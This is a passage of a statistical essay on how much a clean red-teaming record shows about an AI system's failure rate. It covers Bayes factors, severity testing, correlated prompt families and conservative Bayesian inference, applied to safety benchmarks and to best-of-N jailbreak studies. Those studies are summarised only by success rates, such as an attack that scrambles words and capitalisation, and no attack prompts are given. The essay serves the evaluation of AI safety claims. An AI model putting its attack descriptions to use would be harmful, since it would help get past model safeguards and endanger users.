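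A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a Bayes factor of 100 to approve a system. Reaching that factor takes 915 clean trials when comparing a failure rate of 1% with 0.5%, and 9,204 when comparing 0.1% with 0.05%. In the first comparison, 300 clean trials give a factor of only 4.5, so the regulator should approve the system only if the prior odds that it had the lower rate were already at least 22 to 1.

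The rule works badly for the zero-failure claim. With the uniform alternative, the Bayes factor of 301 exceeds the regulator's threshold of 100, yet a system that fails once in 1,000 trials would pass the same test 74% of the time. The rule also needs a single loss for releasing an "unsafe" system. If "unsafe" means any rate above zero, no single loss is suitable, because the category includes both systems that fail once in a trillion uses and systems that fail every other time. Kaur's two rates avoid this problem only by leaving out every rate between them, so a regulator who can assign a loss to each failure would do better to average that loss over the whole posterior distribution.

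### Eight test suites

Kaur applies these formulas to eight published test suites and names five of them. The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite. Kaur assumes the same failure rates for every suite, based on published estimates that Kaur describes as sparse. Kaur also treats prompts as independent, although prompts built from one template tend to succeed or fail together.

Here are the five suites with the running example for comparison. Each Bayes factor measures how strongly a record with no failures supports the lower rate over the higher one.

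| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean record at a rate of 0.1% | BF01, 0.5% against 1% | BF01, 0.05% against 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 78% | 3.5 | 1.13 |
| Running example | 300 | 0.99% | 74% | 4.5 | 1.16 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% | 4.8 | 1.17 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% | 7.5 | 1.22 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% | 13.7 | 1.30 |
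| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% | about 39,000 | 2.9 |

If the true failure rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. If the rate is 0.1%, a suite needs 2,995 prompts, and none of the eight is that large. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, and reasonable changes to the assumed rates would not overturn it.

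Two of the rows cover suites that do not try to elicit harmful outputs. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and check whether a model refuses too much, so a clean record there is no evidence about harmful outputs. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, and a model can pick the right answer and still comply with a dangerous request. Kaur acknowledges both problems but argues that the suites belong in the table because people cite all eight to support the same kind of release decision.

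Kaur also simulated the harder task of showing that a new model fails half as often as an old one. If the old rate is 1%, XSTest would detect the improvement 15% of the time, HarmBench 19%, AdvBench 23% and SafetyBench 59%. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. A developer who runs AdvBench without a failure can put a useful limit on the new model's failure rate, but usually can't show that the model is better than its predecessor.

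### Testing against a threshold

Regulators and developers often care about a particular threshold rather than two rival rates. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) use a one-sided test for this. The default hypothesis is that the system shows the dangerous behaviour at a rate of at least p₀, and the developer has to produce enough evidence to reject it. This burden of proof is sensible because the default hypothesis stands when there are too few trials to reject it.

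When a system passes all n trials, the p-value is (1 − p₀)^n, the chance that a system with a failure rate exactly at the threshold p₀ would do the same. With 300 clean trials, the p-value is 0.049 for a threshold of 1%, low enough to reject at the 5% level, but 0.74 for a threshold of 0.1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found several widely cited evaluations too small to support their accompanying policy claims.

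The test cannot work with a threshold of exactly zero. Every system has a failure rate of at least zero, so no data could reject the default. The team must therefore name a positive rate that it would accept.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version, which checks the evidence after each trial and stops when it is strong enough either way. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent, mostly because it doesn't have to plan for failures that never happen. Suppose a team wants at most a 5% chance of passing a system that fails on 1% of trials, and at least an 80% chance of passing one that fails on 0.2%. A fixed-length test needs 628 trials and allows two failures. The standard sequential test passes the system once the results are 16 times as likely under a 0.2% failure rate as under a 1% rate, which takes 345 clean trials. After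 300 clean trials, they are only about 11 times as likely, so the team would have to continue. Each failure raises the number of clean trials needed by 200.

Testing for many dangerous capabilities also raises the chance that at least one category will show no failures by luck. If a system fails on 1% of trials in each of 20 categories, and a team runs 300 trials in each, there is a 63% chance that at least one category will have no failures. If the developer reports only the categories without failures, readers will see a Bayes factor of 301 in favor of a zero failure rate and won't know that the result was selected from a larger set. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections, named after Bonferroni and Simes. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 categories, the 5% becomes 0.25%, and claiming that a category's failure rate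 is below 1% requires 597 trials without a failure instead of 299.

### Mayo's objection and the Bayesian reply

The Bayes factor makes no such correction, which is part of the philosopher Deborah Mayo's case against using it as a test. Mayo (2025) argues in *Severe Testing* that data support a claim only if the method would probably have exposed any faults in the claim. She calls this severity. A Bayes factor depends only on how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses, so it doesn't account for how often the same procedure would give a misleading answer, or how many other results the researcher looked at first.

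Her rule for negative results fits a clean record neatly. The record is good evidence that θ is below some value if a system with that failure rate would very probably have failed at least once. For 300 trials:

| Claim | Chance of at least one failure if θ were at the stated value |
|---|---|
| θ is below 1% | 95% |
| θ is below 0.5% | 78% |
| θ is below 0.1% | 26% |
| θ is below 0.01% | 3% |

The claim that θ is exactly zero has passed with practically no severity, the least of any claim here, because θ could be above zero but so low that the test had almost no chance of detecting it. The Bayes factor for the same claim is 301.

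Mayo blames the prior. Bayes factor tests often put half the probability on the exact null and spread the rest over a wide range, and she says nothing then controls the chance of missing a small but real effect. Such a test can therefore miss a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. She also objects to comparing hypotheses that do not cover all the possibilities. For example, one white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so gives "90% of swans are white" an infinite Bayes factor against it, even though nobody has checked whether the share is 90% or 30%.

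She is answering the Bayesian case made by van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*. They agree that the Bayes factor ignores severity once the data are in, and say that researchers should address severity when planning the experiment, by choosing hypotheses that make specific and clearly different predictions and calculating how likely the experiment is to mislead them. In one of their examples, comparing two groups of 36 people has a 9.6% chance of favouring "no effect" when there is a moderate effect, and a 55% chance of being inconclusive. With 190 people in each group, the chance of misleading evidence is at most 1%, whichever hypothesis is true.

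Van Dongen and colleagues also object that severity ignores context. In Mayo's example, a plant discharges water at a measured average of 152 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency. She calculates low severity for the claim that the true average is above 153. Her critics say the figure would be the same whether the water is normally at 150 degrees or at 100. Mayo replies that a reading so far above a normal 100 would make her suspect the thermometer, but wouldn't be evidence that the true average is above 153. The objection still has some force in red-teaming. A simple hard-coded block and a language model that each pass 300 trials get identical severity figures, whereas a prior can include the good reasons to trust the block more.

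The planning calculation is the more important part of the reply, and for a clean record it depends entirely on the alternative hypothesis. If the alternative is a single failure rate, the Bayes factor is exactly 1 divided by the chance that a system with that rate passes every trial. A factor of 20 then means a 5% chance of being misled by such a system, so the two camps are reporting the same fact in different forms. If the alternative averages over many rates, the Bayes factor no longer gives the chance that a system with a particular rate passes. Under the uniform alternative, a fallible system has only a 1 in 301 chance of passing 300 trials, so a team that planned its test this way would think the test very unlikely to mislead it. But a system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 74% chance of passing.

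A Bayesian can fix this by planning the test around the failure rates that matter. Against a rate of 0.001, 300 clean trials favor zero by a factor of only 1.35, so the team would know before starting that the test could not settle the question. Mayo finds this kind of fix inadequate because van Dongen and colleagues calculate the risk of error assuming that one chosen competitor is true, while she wants it calculated assuming that the claim is false in any way. She adds that, by their own principles, a poor result at the planning stage cannot weaken the evidence once the trials are done.

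Mayo is right that, with a sharp null and a uniform alternative, a test can produce a large Bayes factor even if it had little chance of finding the fault. She acknowledges that this does not count against Bayesian inference as a whole. Without the point mass, the same uniform prior gives a 26% posterior probability that θ is at most 0.001, and her severity calculation for "θ is below 0.1%" also gives 26%. The first figure is a probability that the claim is true and the second measures how severely the claim was tested, but neither supports announcing a failure rate of zero. Mayo asks Bayesians to publish a severity assessment beside each Bayes factor. For a red team, this would mean reporting, next to the Bayes factor of 301, that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have passed the test about three times in four.

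## Trials grouped by prompt, template or topic

The Bayes factor of 301 assumes that the 300 trials are independent once θ is fixed. Testers often draw several responses to one prompt, try a dozen paraphrases of it, or fill a single template with a list of subjects. Trials built from the same prompt, template or topic form a prompt family, and their outcomes tend to agree. A system that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal provides less evidence than a refusal of a request from a different family.

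Repeated responses to one prompt can agree almost completely. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models and drew 20 responses to each, at several randomness settings. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the prompts got the same label all 20 times, so a single response to any of those prompts would have given the same label as all 20.

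Results also vary by topic. In Larsen's data, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, and compliance with them averaged 46%. None of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable. Many self-harm trials without a failure would therefore be weak evidence about copyright requests.

Treating repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of separate things is an old mistake. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, credits Hurlbert with formalizing it as "pseudoreplication".

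### Only the alternative changes

If θ is exactly 0, a clean record has probability 1 whether the team sends 300 unrelated prompts or the same prompt 300 times. Dependence between trials can therefore affect the Bayes factor only through its denominator, the probability of a clean record under H1.

When trial outcomes tend to agree, the probability that every trial passes goes up. For example, two trials that each fail 10% of the time will both pass 81% of the time if they are independent, and 90% of the time if they always agree.

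The same thing happens when families merely differ in how often they fail. Suppose half the families never fail and the other half fail on 2% of trials, for an average of 1%. With 30 trials per family, a family from the second half is clean 55% of the time, so a random family is clean 77% of the time. If every family had a 1% failure rate, the figure would be 74%. Variation raises the figure because (1 − θ)^m curves upwards as a function of θ. A fallible system is therefore more likely to produce a clean record, which lowers the Bayes factor.

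Dependence can also be negative. If a team chooses prompts so that each one probes a weakness the others would miss, a fallible system is less likely to pass them all than it would be if the trials were independent. But families of similar prompts produce positive dependence, as do consecutive trials that share a temporary condition.

### From 301 down to 2

In the extreme case, all 300 trials share one outcome, as when a team runs one prompt 300 times under strictly deterministic decoding. The record is clean if that one outcome is a pass, which has probability 1 − θ. Under the uniform alternative, the average of 1 − θ is 1/2, so

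BF01 = 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2.

The Bayes factor is 2 whether there are three trials, 300 or three million. A team that started with even odds would end with a 67% probability that the failure rate is exactly zero, instead of 99.7%.

Now suppose the 300 trials come from ten families of 30, and each family passes or fails as a whole. The probability that all ten pass is (1 − θ)^10, which averages 1/11 under the uniform alternative. The Bayes factor is therefore 11, which raises a 50% prior probability for the zero-failure claim to 92%. In general, g such families give a factor of g + 1 if they all pass. More responses from the same ten families would not change the factor, but one passing response from an eleventh family would raise it to 12.

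Against an alternative failure rate of 1%, the 300 independent trials gave a Bayes factor of 20.4. Ten families that each pass or fail as a whole give only 1/0.99^10, or 1.11, which is almost no evidence.

### Partial agreement

Most families fall between these extremes. The usual model for them is the beta-binomial, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, apply to test questions that share a passage of text. In red-team terms, each family j has its own failure rate θⱼ, drawn from the distribution

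Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)),

and the trials within the family are independent at that rate. The average of the family rates is θ, and d controls how closely they cluster around it. The correlation between two trials in the same family is

ρ = 1/(d + 1).

The correlation ρ is close to 0 when d is large, because all families then have nearly the same failure rate. It approaches 1 as d approaches 0, where each family fails either almost always or almost never. After one failure, the probability that another trial in the same family fails rises from θ to θ + ρ(1 − θ). With θ at 1% and ρ at 0.1, it rises from 1% to 10.9%.

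The probability that a family of m trials is clean is a product with one term for each trial:

P(clean family) = [d(1 − θ)/d] × [(d(1 − θ) + 1)/(d + 1)] × … × [(d(1 − θ) + m − 1)/(d + m − 1)].

The terms get closer to 1 as the family goes on, since each clean trial makes it more likely that this family is one of the safe ones. With θ = 1% and ρ = 0.1, d is 9, and a family of 30 has probability

8.91/9 × 9.91/10 × … × 37.91/38 = 0.873

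of being clean. Independent trials would give 0.740, and an all-or-nothing family 0.99. Ten such families are all clean with probability 0.873^10, or 0.256. The Bayes factor against a rate of 1% is therefore 3.9, when independent trials would have given 20.4. A correlation of only 0.1 removes most of the evidence.

For the uniform alternative, we average the probability of ten clean families over all values of θ. The Bayes factor is 136 at ρ = 0.1 and 40 at ρ = 0.5.

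### The design effect and its limits

Survey statisticians have a quicker correction, which *GYROval* attributes to Kish. The design effect for families of m trials is

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and dividing n by it gives an effective sample size. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per family and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, which leaves about 29% of the nominal sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller, describes the related adjustment to standard errors as a "sliding scale". At one end each family counts as one observation, and at the other every trial counts in full.

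It is tempting to put the effective sample size into the formula n + 1. For ten families of 30 and the uniform alternative, the results compare as follows:

| Correlation ρ | BF01 from the beta-binomial | Effective sample size | BF01 from the effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 301 | 300 | 301 |
| 0.01 | 264 | 233 | 234 |
| 0.1 | 136 | 77 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 19 | 20 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 11 |

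The two methods agree at both extremes, but between them the shortcut gives little more than half the correct answer. The design effect measures how much grouping inflates the variance of an estimated failure rate. Clustered failures inflate that variance a great deal, because a bad family may contribute five or ten of them. But a zero-failure record ends at the first failure, and further failures make no difference to it.

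ρ also does not determine the probability of a clean record by itself. Suppose that 9.2% of families fail on 10.9% of trials and the others never fail. The average rate and ρ are still 1% and 0.1, but ten families of 30 trials each are all clean 39% of the time, compared with 26% under the beta-binomial. The effective sample size gives 46%. Kaur therefore calls the effective sample size a first-order heuristic and recommends the beta-binomial when grouping is substantial. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for an upper bound on θ, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

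A clean record gives the team no way to estimate ρ, because estimating it requires seeing whether failures bunch together, and there are no failures. The usual standard error, √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n), where θ̂ is the observed failure rate, is zero when θ̂ is 0, which Bowyer and colleagues point out is clearly wrong. The version adjusted for grouping is also zero. Even with some failures, ten families would be too few for the adjusted version, since *GYROval* reports a standard minimum of about 50.

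When ρ is unknown, Bowyer and colleagues put a prior on d and average over it. In their simulations, with between 3 and 100 questions, this was the only method whose intervals contained the true value as often as they should. With their prior, ten clean families of 30 trials each give a Bayes factor of about 28. That prior assumes strong grouping, with a median ρ of about 0.6, so a team with evidence of weaker grouping could justify a higher Bayes factor.

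Earlier tests that produced failures can supply such evidence. In the coding test of Claude Opus 5 from the first section, 27 of the 40 scenarios were clean. If the attempts had been independent at the average failure rate of 0.56%, about 13 would have been. A beta-binomial that matches both the average rate and the 27 clean scenarios has a ρ of about 0.026. This correlation is weak, but with 200 attempts per scenario, it means that 200 clean attempts in one scenario provide about as much evidence as 70 independent ones.

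### Dependence that needs no correction

Trials can also look related because θ is unknown. Under Laplace's rule, for example, each clean trial raises the probability that the next will be clean, because both depend on the same unknown rate. If θ were known, this connection would disappear.

Statisticians call such trials exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a set of outcomes does not depend on their order. A team could not learn from testing without this kind of dependence, and the factor of n + 1 already accounts for it.

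Under the uniform alternative, any two trials have a correlation of 1/3 when θ is unknown. The Bayes factor already accounts for this correlation, so correcting for it again would be a serious error. Putting ρ = 1/3 and m = 300 into the design effect would give an effective sample size of about 3 and a Bayes factor of about 4, instead of 301. The ρ in the design effect must measure only the correlation that would remain if θ were known.

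Trials grouped into families by prompt, template or topic are not exchangeable. Two failures in the same family are more probable than one failure in each of two families, so moving an outcome from one family to another changes the probability of the record. Rearranging trials within a family or swapping two whole families of the same size does not change it.

The two kinds of dependence are easy to confuse because the same formula describes both. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive the probability that a harmful request survives N attempts as B(α, β + N)/B(α, β). The third section used this expression for the probability of a clean record when H1 is a Beta distribution describing a person's uncertainty about one failure rate. In Feng and colleagues' paper, the Beta distribution describes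 differences between requests, which would still exist if every rate were known.

### How much prompts differ

Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful prompts. Under deterministic decoding, the model refused 98 of them. The researchers then randomly sampled 50 responses to each prompt and estimated a separate refusal probability for each prompt. Their best estimate was that 94 prompts had a refusal probability above 95%. At least one prompt was almost never refused. The deterministic test had therefore missed several prompts that failed some of the time.

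Their model gives each prompt an independent Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior. This is reasonable for describing individual prompts, but it would work very badly as the alternative, H1, in a test of the zero-failure claim. Suppose that all 100 prompts passed ten trials each. Because the model treats each prompt in isolation, it would still imply that about 30 of them have a failure rate above 5%. Yet the Bayes factor in favour of zero would be above 10^75, because under H1 each prompt's clean record is a separate coincidence. A shared θ avoids both problems because the results for some prompts then inform the estimates for others. Longjohn and colleagues acknowledge that similar prompts may behave alike, and suggest that one way to allow for this is a hierarchical model, in which the prompts' failure rates come from a common distribution.

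Feng and colleagues measured the differences between prompts on a much larger scale. They tested 159 harmful requests with all twelve combinations of three automated attack methods, two models and two judges, making 10,000 attempts per request for each combination. They tried to predict, from 100 attempts per request, what share of the requests would succeed at least once within 1,000 attempts.

A simple method assumes that each request's true success rate equals its observed rate. If none of the 100 attempts succeeded, it treats the request as unbreakable, which amounts to accepting a zero-failure claim for it. The method's predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for predictions based on a fitted Beta distribution.

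The simple method's errors show how long individual clean records lasted. One attack scrambled words and changed capital letters at random. Against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with one of the judges, it had failed on about 19% of requests after 100 attempts, but on only about 2.5% after 1,000, so nearly nine in ten of the records that were clean at 100 attempts had ended by 1,000. Clean records lasted longer against ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial text. Against GPT-4.1 mini, it had failed on about 37% of requests after 100 attempts and 25% after 1,000, so only about a third of those clean records ended.

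The fitted distributions imply values of ρ between about 0.06 and 0.63. The highest comes from ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1 mini, where about 27% of attempts succeeded. Under the fitted model, a randomly chosen request still has a 30% chance of producing no failures in 300 attempts. If each attempt had targeted a different request, the chance of no failures would have been about 1 in 10^40. A team that ran all 300 trials on one request could therefore report 0 failures for a system that failed on more than a quarter of all attempts.

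The Beta distribution passed goodness-of-fit tests in nine of the twelve combinations. The researchers suggest that some of the other three had too many requests with rates near 0 or 1. They also describe an extension in which a share π of requests is truly unbreakable, for example because a filter always blocks them, and the rest follow a Beta distribution. As the attacker makes more attempts, the success rate then levels off at 1 − π. The zero-failure claim is the case where π is 100%, so a single unbreakable request does little to establish it.

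### Many prompts or many responses

A team that can run 300 trials gets the strongest test of the zero-failure claim by using 300 unrelated prompts once each. Under the uniform alternative, this gives a Bayes factor of 301, compared with 136 for ten families of 30 at ρ = 0.1. Feng and colleagues arrive at a less extreme version of this design for a different purpose, estimating how fast risk grows with repeated attack. In their simulation of 10,000 attempts, about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests worked best.

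A team that collects only one response per prompt cannot measure how much responses to the same prompt vary. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts. The models looked similar with three responses per prompt but differed substantially with 20 to 100. The randomness setting may explain some of the change between tests, since the smaller test used only the lowest setting. But in a preliminary test at that setting, about 5.5% of responses were still failures. A sensible compromise is to send most prompts once and repeat a random subset, which gives the team some basis for choosing ρ if the subset produces failures.

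### Four prompts out of 328

A result for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, shows how a report can mix counts of prompts and responses. Gizmodo reported that the company had tested the model on 328 harmful prompts and that four had drawn a response its developers judged harmful. Kaur found in the model card that Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the judges had scored 1,640 responses, but the four was a count of prompts.

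With prompts as the unit, there were 4 failures in 328 trials, and Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate. But users receive responses, and the published figures are not enough to calculate the failure rate per response. If each of the four prompts drew at least one harmful response, the total was between 4 and 20 out of 1,640, or between 0.24% and 1.2%. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were affected, which is consistent with a high correlation within a family.

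The choice of unit would have mattered just as much if no responses had been harmful. The uniform alternative would then have given a Bayes factor of 329 with prompts as the trials and 1,641 with responses as the trials. The beta-binomial, with five responses per family and ρ = 0.5, would have given about 750.

Kaur wants developers to publish the unit, the number of responses per prompt, and either ρ or an upper limit on it. When an attacker adapts each message to the last reply, the unit should be the whole campaign. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of failures and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. None of the nine documents gave the information about grouping that a reader would need to interpret such a result.

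## Bayesian inference when independence is in doubt

Correcting for prompt families requires a value for ρ, and a record with no failures doesn't help in choosing one. Often the team doesn't know whether its trials are related at all. The prompts may look varied but all rely on the same weak trick, or the judge may have stopped working on the first trial without anyone noticing. A team might be 90% sure that its trials are independent but have no clear idea what is happening if they aren't.

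Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a method for this called conservative Bayesian inference. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

### The least favourable of many priors

An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, with a probability for every range of failure rates. Zhao and colleagues consider this impractical for assessors, who can usually state only a few precise beliefs. In an example from *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that belief. The conservative method updates each of them on the data and reports the lowest resulting posterior probability of the claim, which its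 users call "confidence".

Suppose our red team is 80% sure that θ is at most 0.1%, and wants to know how sure it can be, after 300 clean and independent trials, that θ is at most 1%. The worst prior puts the 80% on exactly 0.1%, because a clean record is less likely there than at any lower rate. It puts the other 20% just above 1%, the rate over the limit at which a clean record is most likely. The posterior probability is then

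0.8 × 0.999^300 / (0.8 × 0.999^300 + 0.2 × 0.99^300) = 0.593/(0.593 + 0.010) ≈ 98.4%.

Every other prior that fits the team's one belief gives at least this much.

The method cannot help test the zero-failure claim itself, because the worst prior then takes as its alternative a failure rate so close to zero that a clean record leaves the odds almost unchanged. Research on the method therefore mostly concerns claims that θ is below some positive limit.

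### Trials that depend on the one before

Salako and Zhao (2022) extend the method to trials that may not be independent in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They use J. Klotz's 1973 model, in which each outcome depends only on the one before it. Its two parameters are the failure rate θ and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals θ, the trials are independent. If λ is higher, failures and passes tend to come in runs, and if it is lower, they alternate more often than in independent trials.

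These two numbers also fix q, the probability that a failure follows a pass. For every trial to have the same overall failure rate, θ must equal θλ + (1 − θ)q, so

q = (1 − λ)θ/(1 − θ).

A clean record consists of one pass on the first trial and n − 1 further passes that each follow a pass:

P(clean record) = (1 − θ) × [1 − (1 − λ)θ/(1 − θ)]^(n−1).

For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, the formula gives:

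| λ | Probability of a clean record | Bayes factor for zero against 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strongest negative dependence) | 4.8% | 21 |
| 0.01 (independence) | 4.9% | 20.4 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 1.04 |
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 |

When λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and 300 trials provide about as much evidence as 30 independent ones. When λ is 1, all the trials share one outcome, so the probability of observing no failures is 1 − θ for any n.

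### Confidence that rises and then falls

Salako and Zhao's main example is a nuclear reactor's protection system, which must fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). Three assessors have different Beta priors for the failure rate, all with a mean of one in 10,000. Each assessor gives a 5% probability to positive dependence between demands and 5% to negative dependence, but has no view on how strong the dependence would be or which failure rates it would go with.

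The conservative method fills these gaps with the least favourable assumptions. It assigns the doubt about positive dependence to systems that exceed the limit and sets their λ to 1, which makes them as likely as possible to pass. It assigns the doubt about negative dependence to systems within the limit and sets their λ to 0, which makes them slightly less likely to pass.

For all three assessors, confidence that the system meets the limit rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero, although no demand ever fails. Putting the three priors into Salako and Zhao's formula gives:

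| Prior | Confidence before testing | Peak confidence | Clean trials at the peak | Confidence at that point if independence were certain | Clean trials before confidence is back where it started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 20000) | 59% | 76% | 20,000 | 91% | 53,000 |
| Beta(1, 10000) | 63% | 83% | 22,000 | 96% | 106,000 |
| Beta(0.1, 1000) | 83% | 93% | 28,000 | 99.8% | 1.6 billion |

Confidence falls because a long clean record eventually becomes improbable under every explanation except a system just over the limit whose outcomes all agree. Such a system passes every trial with probability 0.9999, however large n is, while an independent system with any positive failure rate, even one far below the limit, is almost certain to fail eventually. Salako and Zhao prove that the first explanation eventually outweighs the others if the assessor has any doubt about whether outcomes are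 positively dependent, and that confidence rises to certainty if the assessor has no such doubt.

Such agreement can arise because the demands were unusually easy, or because the procedure that decides whether the system passed is faulty and misses every failure. Classical statistics doesn't protect against these problems either. If the trials are independent, about 46,000 without a failure give 99% confidence in the limit, but by then the second assessor's conservative confidence has already fallen from 83% to 78%.

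Doubt about negative dependence has no visible effect on these curves. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, λ is 0.0001 under independence, so negative dependence can lower it only to 0, while positive dependence can raise it as far as 1. Lowering λ to 0 raises the chance of a failure after a pass from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,999. A change that small would make a clean record three times less likely only after about a hundred million trials.

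### Futile tests and useful failures

In their follow-up paper, Salako and Zhao no longer require a complete prior for the failure rate. The assessor states only the probability, g, that the system meets an ambitious "engineering goal" ε, which is stricter than the required limit b. Let d be the doubt about positive dependence, and leave out negative dependence. The lowest confidence in the limit after n clean trials is then

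g(1 − ε)^n / [g(1 − ε)^n + (1 − g − d)(1 − b)^n + d(1 − b)].

The three terms in the denominator stand for a system that just meets the goal, an independent system just over the limit, and a perfectly dependent system just over the limit. With a limit of one in 10,000 and a 70% prior probability of meeting the goal, the formula gives:

| Clean trials | Goal of 1 in 100,000, no doubt | Goal of 1 in 100,000, 5% doubt | Goal of exactly zero, 5% doubt |
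|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 82% | 83% |
| 30,000 | 97% | 89% | 92% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 84% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.06% | 93% |

Confidence does not fall in this way if the failure probability could be exactly zero, as it might be for a simple program with no faults. A system that cannot fail produces a clean record with probability 1, so clean trials never weaken this explanation. Confidence levels off at g/[g + d(1 − b)], here 93.3%. The remaining 6.7% is the probability of the perfectly dependent system, and further clean trials cannot reduce it.

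That 93.3% is confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, not the probability that the rate is zero. As the limit b approaches zero, the formula's result falls back to g, the 70% that the assessor started with.

When the failure rate cannot be zero, even a small doubt about independence can greatly raise the upper bound on that rate. After 100,000 trials without a failure, with a goal of one failure in 100,000, an assessor who is certain of independence can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0047%. Salako and Zhao find that a 0.35% doubt about independence raises that bound to around 10%.

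If d is at least 1 − g, clean trials cannot raise the worst-case confidence, because the assessor cannot rule out that every system over the limit would pass through perfect dependence between trials. For example, with a 70% chance of meeting the goal and a 30% doubt about independence, each clean trial lowers the worst-case confidence if the goal is positive. If the goal is exactly zero, confidence stays at about 70% however many clean trials there are.

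After enough trials, a few failures can support more confidence than none. When λ is 1, the trials either all fail or all pass, so a record with both outcomes rules out that value. Salako and Zhao illustrate this with self-driving cars and a limit of one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers. Worst-case confidence eventually falls if there are no failures but can approach certainty if there are a few, although this requires much more driving, and more still if the failures were consecutive.

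The effect can also occur outside worst-case reasoning. After 100,000 clean trials, the worst prior for the second reactor assessor gives a confidence of 65%. Someone who actually held that prior and saw one failure in those trials instead of none would be more than 99.9% confident, because the failure would rule out the perfectly dependent systems. The conservative method doesn't allow this jump, because after a failure a different prior becomes the worst one, with λ a little below 1.

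None of this helps an assessor whose engineering goal was exactly zero. The failure eliminates all of g, and the remaining probability could all lie above the limit. Worst-case confidence in the limit therefore drops to zero, and later clean trials cannot restore it.

### Worst-case forecasts

A team may care less about θ than about whether the next m trials will be free of failures. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the lowest possible predicted probability of that outcome. They assume independent trials here, so only the prior is in doubt.

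Under a uniform prior on the failure rate, 4,602 clean trials give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be clean. Salako and Muhammad keep only the probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges: failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Many other priors give these ranges the same probabilities, and the worst of them requires 46,861 clean trials for the same forecast. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the priors spread probability within each range.

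They also cover systems that may have a failure rate of exactly zero. In the running example, suppose the team gives H0 a prior probability of 1/2 and has no view about the rate if H0 is false. After 300 clean trials, the forecasts are:

| Next trials | Chance that all are clean, uniform alternative | The same, worst alternative | Failure rate in the worst alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99.8% | 83% | 1 in 341 |
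| 10,000 | 99.7% | 54% | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 50.1% | 1 in 114,000 |

The 300 trials raise the worst-case forecast for a million uses only a tenth of a percentage point above the prior probability that the team gave to a failure rate of zero.

The last column changes because the worst alternative failure rate has to be low enough to be compatible with no failures in the 300 trials, but high enough to make a failure likely in the forecast period, so no single prior is the most cautious for every forecast. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the worst prior for one question to answer another always errs towards optimism. For example, if the team kept the rate of 1 in 341 for its million-use forecast, it would get 71% instead of 50.1%.

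### Whether worst-case priors are too artificial

Hardly anyone believes that a system is either perfectly dependent and just over the limit or independent and safely below it. The worst prior also depends on the number of trials and their results, so nobody could have specified it before the trials. It seems odd to use such a prior to judge whether a system is acceptable.

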